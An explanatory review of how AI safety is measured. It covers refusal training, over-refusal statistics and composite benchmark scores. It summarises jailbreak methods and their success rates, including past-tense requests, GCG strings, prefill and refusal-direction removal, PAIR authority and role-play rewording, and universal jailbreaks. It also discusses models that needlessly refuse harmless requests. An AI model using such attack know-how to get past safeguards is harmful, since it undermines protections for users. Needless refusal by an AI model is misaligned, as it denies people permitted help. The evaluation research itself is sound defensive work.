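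Training a model to resist attacks doesn't have to make it refuse more harmless requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that carry over from other models, and reports how often five models refused 500 harmless but sensitive prompts with and without it. With the defence, the refusal rate fell for three models, including Llama 3 (from 39.6% to 35.2%), and rose by 1 percentage point for Qwen and 12.8 for Vicuna. None of the GCG strings that the researchers optimised on two other models worked against the defended Llama 3.

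The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and the reasons that follow it. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only which parts of the refusals they kept. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Average success rate on four jailbreak benchmarks |
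|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 25% |
| Stock phrase and reasons | 39% | 21% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 20% |

Leaving out the stock phrase made the model much more willing to answer harmless requests without making it easier to jailbreak. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Kim and Kim think a stock phrase teaches a model to link refusal with alarming words, because the same few words follow every harmful request. When the reasons mentioned the specific request, the model did better still, answering 80% of the harmless requests. The reasons-only version did slightly worse on the plain requests in one harmful set, answering 6% of them, up from 2%.

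### Principles or a list of attacks

Some of these results favour teaching a model general principles over training it against a list of attacks. Such a list is never complete because people keep inventing new attacks, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes. Training on plain harmful requests, which contain no attack, gave broad protection in *AttentionSwitch*. A model that has learned why a request is harmful should also have less reason to refuse a harmless one that shares its wording, as Kim and Kim found.

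Another way to avoid training against a list of attacks is to train against the failure they have in common. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from random layers and at random points in the text during training, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. This cut attack success rates by about 95% across four families of open models and six kinds of attack. Some of the attacks were new to the models, but the training had simulated two of the six, prefill attacks and the removal of the refusal direction, so the average overstates how well the protection transfers to new attacks.

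Related methods can have side effects that are hard to predict. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's activations while it learns to behave safely. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected this to spread refusal over more directions in Llama 2 7B. It instead concentrated refusal, with two directions accounting for about three quarters of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The model held up better when a refusal direction taken from another version was removed. With its own direction removed, it refused only 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard model under the same test. That gap is small enough to be chance, but a version trained with disturbances to its input did clearly better, at 38.1%.

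The main objection to relying on principles is that a model can learn a principle and still misapply it. OpenAI trained o1-preview and o1-mini to reason about its usage policies before answering, which is about as close to teaching principles as training got in 2024. Past-tense requests still succeeded against them 78% and 84% of the time, although the answers tended to be less specific and so less useful to an attacker. Kim and Kim's reasons also did not make their models noticeably harder to jailbreak, and helped almost entirely by reducing needless refusals. Training on a few hundred past-tense examples, by contrast, completely closed the past-tense gap.

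Broad training also protects better against an average attack than against a persistent attacker. After Khan and P's fine-tuning, a single unseen attack string worked about 5% of the time, but when they chose the best of 34 strings for each message, the success rate was 58%. The rate would have been about 83% if the strings had worked independently, so some messages were safe from nearly all of them. Even after broad training, a developer has to watch for the attacks that work and add training examples of each, as Peng and colleagues did with their classifier, along with harmless requests in the same disguise.

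## What an aggregate safety score can and cannot say

Developers and buyers often see safety results as a composite score, which combines several scores into one. For a composite to measure a trait, a higher score on every part must mean more of the same thing, the parts must measure something shared, and the weights must be justified. Each part must also rank models reliably. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) began with 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that failed this last condition. Four were too saturated to separate the models. The other four failed a comparison with published results, meant to catch benchmarks that reward following an output format more than ability.

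### Scores that cancel out

In the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score by answering harmless requests. The correlations between the three tests therefore average (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) / 3 ≈ −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing raises the score, changes the average to (0.89 + 0.67 + 0.77) / 3 ≈ 0.78.

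The reversal also made the composite easier to estimate. With 25 well-chosen prompts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79 on the original composite and 0.96 on the reversed one. They saw the same effect in the average of all eight tests, which had a mean correlation of only 0.10. For that average, reversing OR-Bench-Hard improved the ranking from 25 random prompts more than any method of choosing better prompts did.

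But the reversed composite measures strictness, not safety, as three invented models show:

| | Harmful requests refused, both tests | Harmless requests answered | Ordinary average | Average with harmless test reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning model | 90% | 95% | 92% | 62% |
| Strict model | 95% | 40% | 77% | 83% |
| Model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The reversed average gives a perfect score to the model that refuses everything. The ordinary average ranks the models more sensibly, even though its component scores don't rise and fall together.

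That is possible because an average can also be used to add up the damage from different kinds of failure. Rent and food prices needn't be correlated for a household budget to make sense, and harmful answers and needless refusals needn't be correlated for a safety score to combine them. The score then depends on how they are weighted. The ordinary average above counts harmful requests twice because two of the three tests cover them, so a model that refuses everything gets 67% and one that answers everything gets 33%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to justify their weights and to check whether each new benchmark measures anything that the others don't.

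### Choosing the weights

Weights can be based on how people will use a model. In the hospital help desk example, models A and B both had an average attack success rate of 13%, but model A was weak against false claims of authority and model B against format attacks. If 70% of the attacks on the help desk were false claims of authority and each of the other three types made up 10%, model A would fail against 29.2% of attacks and model B against 7.6%. A coding company with different attackers could reasonably use other weights and prefer model A.

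A composite score can also give one measure extra weight by accident. An appendix to *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* combines four sub-scores for 12 models. Two of them, the attack success rate and a measure of uplift, correlate at 0.996, so the composite in effect counts attack success twice. The study acknowledges this and labels the composite "descriptive only".

The study combines the four sub-scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root. This penalises uneven results. A model with sub-scores of 80, 80, 80 and 20 has an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of about 57. However, the study also rescales each sub-score so that the best of the 12 models gets 100 and the worst gets 0. A zero on any sub-score makes the composite zero, which is why Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0. Adding a weaker model to the test could raise that score even if Qwen's answers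 stayed the same.

### High consistency with more than one trait

Evaluators often justify a composite by its internal consistency, which they usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised scores with an average correlation of r,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Values above 0.7 conventionally count as acceptable. The formula is the same as the one for averaging repeated answers, with r in place of the reliability of a single answer.

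A high alpha doesn't prove that the scores measure one trait. In the earlier example with two factors correlated at 0.5, two of the six correlations between attack types were 0.64 and four were 0.32, for an average of about 0.427. Alpha is then 4 × 0.427 / (1 + 3 × 0.427) ≈ 0.75, which passes the usual threshold even though there are two factors.

Alpha also rises with the number of tests. If ten tests depend on one factor and ten on an unrelated one, all with loadings of 0.8, the average correlation between tests is about 0.30, but alpha is about 0.90. A developer could therefore report excellent consistency for a large set of tests that measures two unrelated skills. Alpha estimates how closely the composite would agree with another composite made from similar tests, but it can't replace a factor analysis.

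### How reliable is a broad safety score?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether one score could summarise safety in a broader sense. It tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal. Each model answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts. The study scored 60,112 answers in total.

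The study's measure of a composite's reliability is the generalizability coefficient, G. In its simplest form,

G = V / (V + I/n)

V is the variance in models' general level of safety, I is the variance from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tests, and n is the number of tests. In this form, G equals alpha. Gringras's version also takes account of the scaffolds.

The March version of the study estimated G at 0.000 and concluded that any composite would have zero reliability, however many tests it included. But the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.752, so the data were also compatible with a composite about as consistent as the one with an alpha of 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro came last on sycophancy and second on bias, and reversals like this lower G. Its sycophancy result was partly a measurement error, because the scoring program couldn't read 70.5% of the model's answers and counted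 them as failures.

The October revision leaves out Gemini and estimates G at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. It no longer claims that the reliability is zero, only that such an uncertain composite shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. That is a much better reading of the evidence, because five models are too few to tell whether G is 0.251 or zero. The difference matters because, by the simple formula, tripling the number of similar tests would raise a G of 0.251 to about 0.50, but no number of tests would help if G were zero.

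The choice of benchmarks matters even more for the question of refusal, because none of the four mainly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The over-refusal benchmark comes closest, but the model should answer 375 of its 500 prompts. We have little reason to expect a model that avoids social stereotypes to be good at resisting jailbreaks, and in Ai2's analysis bias scores had almost no correlation with the safety trait. A low G here is therefore a reason to distrust a score that mixes bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusals, but it has little bearing on a score that averages resistance to several attack types.

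### The same model under another test

Gringras also found that the test format alone could change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Models gave the non-sycophantic answer 19.6 points more often when they answered freely than when they chose from a list. On the bias benchmark, the gap is 4.8 points in the revised study, down from 16.2 in the March version.

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free ones, so these gaps reflect the whole method of measurement. They don't show that the models behaved less safely in one format. If every score moved by the same amount, the ranking would survive, but on sycophancy it didn't:

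| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.2 looks better in one format and Opus in the other. Averaging over models can also hide such changes. One scaffold splits each question into parts and usually drops the answer options. It lowered Opus's sycophancy score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average over the five models other than Gemini changed by less than half a point.

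A model's safety score can depend more on how its answers are judged than on which prompts it is given. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the prompts from five benchmarks and scored the answers with each benchmark's judging method. ForbiddenQuestions' own judge labelled 97.4% of answers to its prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's judge, which checks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12% of answers to the same prompts unsafe. Changing the judge typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points compared with 9.9), though with 13 models the difference was only borderline significant.

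Rankings were more stable than rates, at least at the extremes. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models with their refusal behaviour removed always ranked among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were far less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. An aggregate score is therefore more useful for identifying a very unsafe model than for choosing between two reasonable candidates, which is what most buyers want to do.

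### The average and the worst case

An attacker who can choose the attack type won't choose one at random. Here are two models with the same average:

| | ASR for four attack types | Average | Attacker picks the best type | Attacker tries all four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 10% | 10–40% |
| Uneven model | 0%, 0%, 0%, 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The average is a fair summary if attacks of each type are equally common, as they might be among casual users copying tricks from the internet. But an attacker who first studies the models to find their weaknesses gets a harmful answer four times as often from the uneven model.

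The last column assumes that the attacker tries every type on each request. Against the even model, this attacker succeeds on only 10% of requests if the four types all work on the same ones, 40% if each works on different ones, and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% if their successes are independent. The even model may therefore be hardly any safer against a patient attacker.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* calls this last measure union coverage. It is the share of requests for which at least one of the tested versions of an attack succeeded:

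union coverage = requests broken by at least one version / all requests

The study tested PAIR, a rewording attack with three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and endorsement by an authority. After three rounds of rewording, these sets broke Mistral-7B on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 requests, respectively, and at least one set succeeded on 88%. The gap between the best version and all versions counted together was wider for an attack that teaches the model an invented code. The best of its 36 versions succeeded on 17% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and the average version on 2.7%, but at least one version succeeded on 43%.

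*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* concludes that the three sets of instructions are complementary because they break different requests. But some of the gain comes from trying more often. If every request had a 69% chance of breaking with the authority instructions, three independent runs of that set would break 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 97% of them. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 88%. To show that the three sets exploit different weaknesses, researchers would have to compare the share of requests broken by at least one set with the share broken by at least one of three runs of the best set.

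Union coverage also can't fall when testers add another attack, so a laboratory that tests thoroughly will make its own model look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues' condition for comparing attack success rates matters especially here. Two models' union coverage is comparable only if they faced the same requests and attacks, with the same number of tries.

The result for the best single version represents what an attacker can do if they have to choose one version in advance and use it for everything. Union coverage better describes an attacker who sees a refusal and tries something else, while the average suits one who doesn't know which version works. The study therefore recommends that researchers publish all three figures.

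### What current scoreboards publish

Public scoreboards make quite different choices:

| Scoreboard | Headline result | Main breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS's Risk Index | Average of six tests | By test |
| MLCommons | Grade in five bands and change under attack | By model, harm topic and attack category |
| FAR.AI | Number of widely effective jailbreaks found and cost of finding one | By model and risk domain |

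*AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes the organisation's index, which ranks models by their average score on six tests for high-risk behaviour. CAIS runs the tests itself, so the models at least face the same questions. But the average depends on which behaviours CAIS chose to test, and good results on some tests can offset a bad result on another.

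Maple and colleagues grade models for MLCommons by comparing each model's rate of unsafe answers with a reference model's. A model earns "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference rate were 10%, models with rates of 6% and 14% would both earn "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%.

MLCommons also publishes the Resilience Gap, the rise in the rate of unsafe answers when a jailbreak is added to the same requests. The gap separates resistance to jailbreaks from ordinary safety, which an average mixes together, but it is not a safety score by itself. A model that gives unsafe answers half the time with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero, while one that goes from 1% to 8% has a gap of seven points. Maple and colleagues treat these properties as separate and recommend reading both alongside a model's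 capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

The research organisation FAR.AI focuses on determined attackers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

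| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These figures are easier to interpret than an average of 1,500 success rates, most of which describe attacks that nobody would reuse. Zero occurrences in 1,000 random tries is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. It covered whole products, including any separate filters, so a zero doesn't mean that the model itself refused every time.

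Even a worst-case count can hide an important change. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. The total for random jailbreaks went up. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that Grok 4.5 was less safe, while someone worried mainly about biological weapons would conclude that it was safer.

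### One number, a profile or both

The best argument for a single number is that people will use one anyway. A government comparing 30 models or a journalist writing a headline will not read 30 tables. If evaluators don't publish a defensible average, someone else will probably publish a worse one. An average is also less noisy than the scores it combines. MLCommons uses 24 requests for each of 11 topics. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 10%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for one topic and under 2 for all 264 requests.

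Average scores can look more precise than they are. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) ranked 20 models, now old, by their share of safe answers in ten domains. The averages ran from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 down to 52.4% for Command R, yet a follow-up test found no significant difference between any two models. The test was conservative, since it apparently didn't account for some domains being hard for every model, but the models' exact ranks still meant little.

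A profile gives a separate result for each attack type or topic, which a buyer with a particular use needs. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that work with outside tools, found that ten of 13 models had "spiky" defences, strong against some attacks and weak against others. But its statistical test established only that some of the 20 attack types succeed more often than others. One type, identity injection, succeeded every time. If all 13 models are strong and weak against the same attacks, the profiles help a developer decide what to repair but don't help a buyer choose between models.

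It is also easy to read too much into a profile, because the score for each attack type is noisy. Suppose a model's general level of resistance predicts an attack success rate of 10% for persuasion, but a small test finds 30%. If the test's reliability is 0.5, half of the 20-point gap is probably noise, and the best estimate is about 20%. Evaluators who publish profiles should therefore include uncertainty intervals or adjust results from small samples towards the model's general level in this way.

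Publishing both the average and the profile across attack types makes sense because they provide different information. The average can give a rough ranking if the evaluator states the weights and reports over-refusal separately. The profile should include the rate for each attack type, the worst of those rates, and the union coverage with the number of tries. The evaluator should use the same judge and test format for every model, and name them. If the attack types turn out to share one strong factor, the profile will add little to the average, but evaluators need the results for each attack type to find that out.

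Measuring a profile need not take much more testing than measuring a single score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each model's next prompt based on its earlier answers, and about ten prompts per test produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. To do the same for persuasion or format attacks, researchers would first have to test a large set of prompts of each type on many models.
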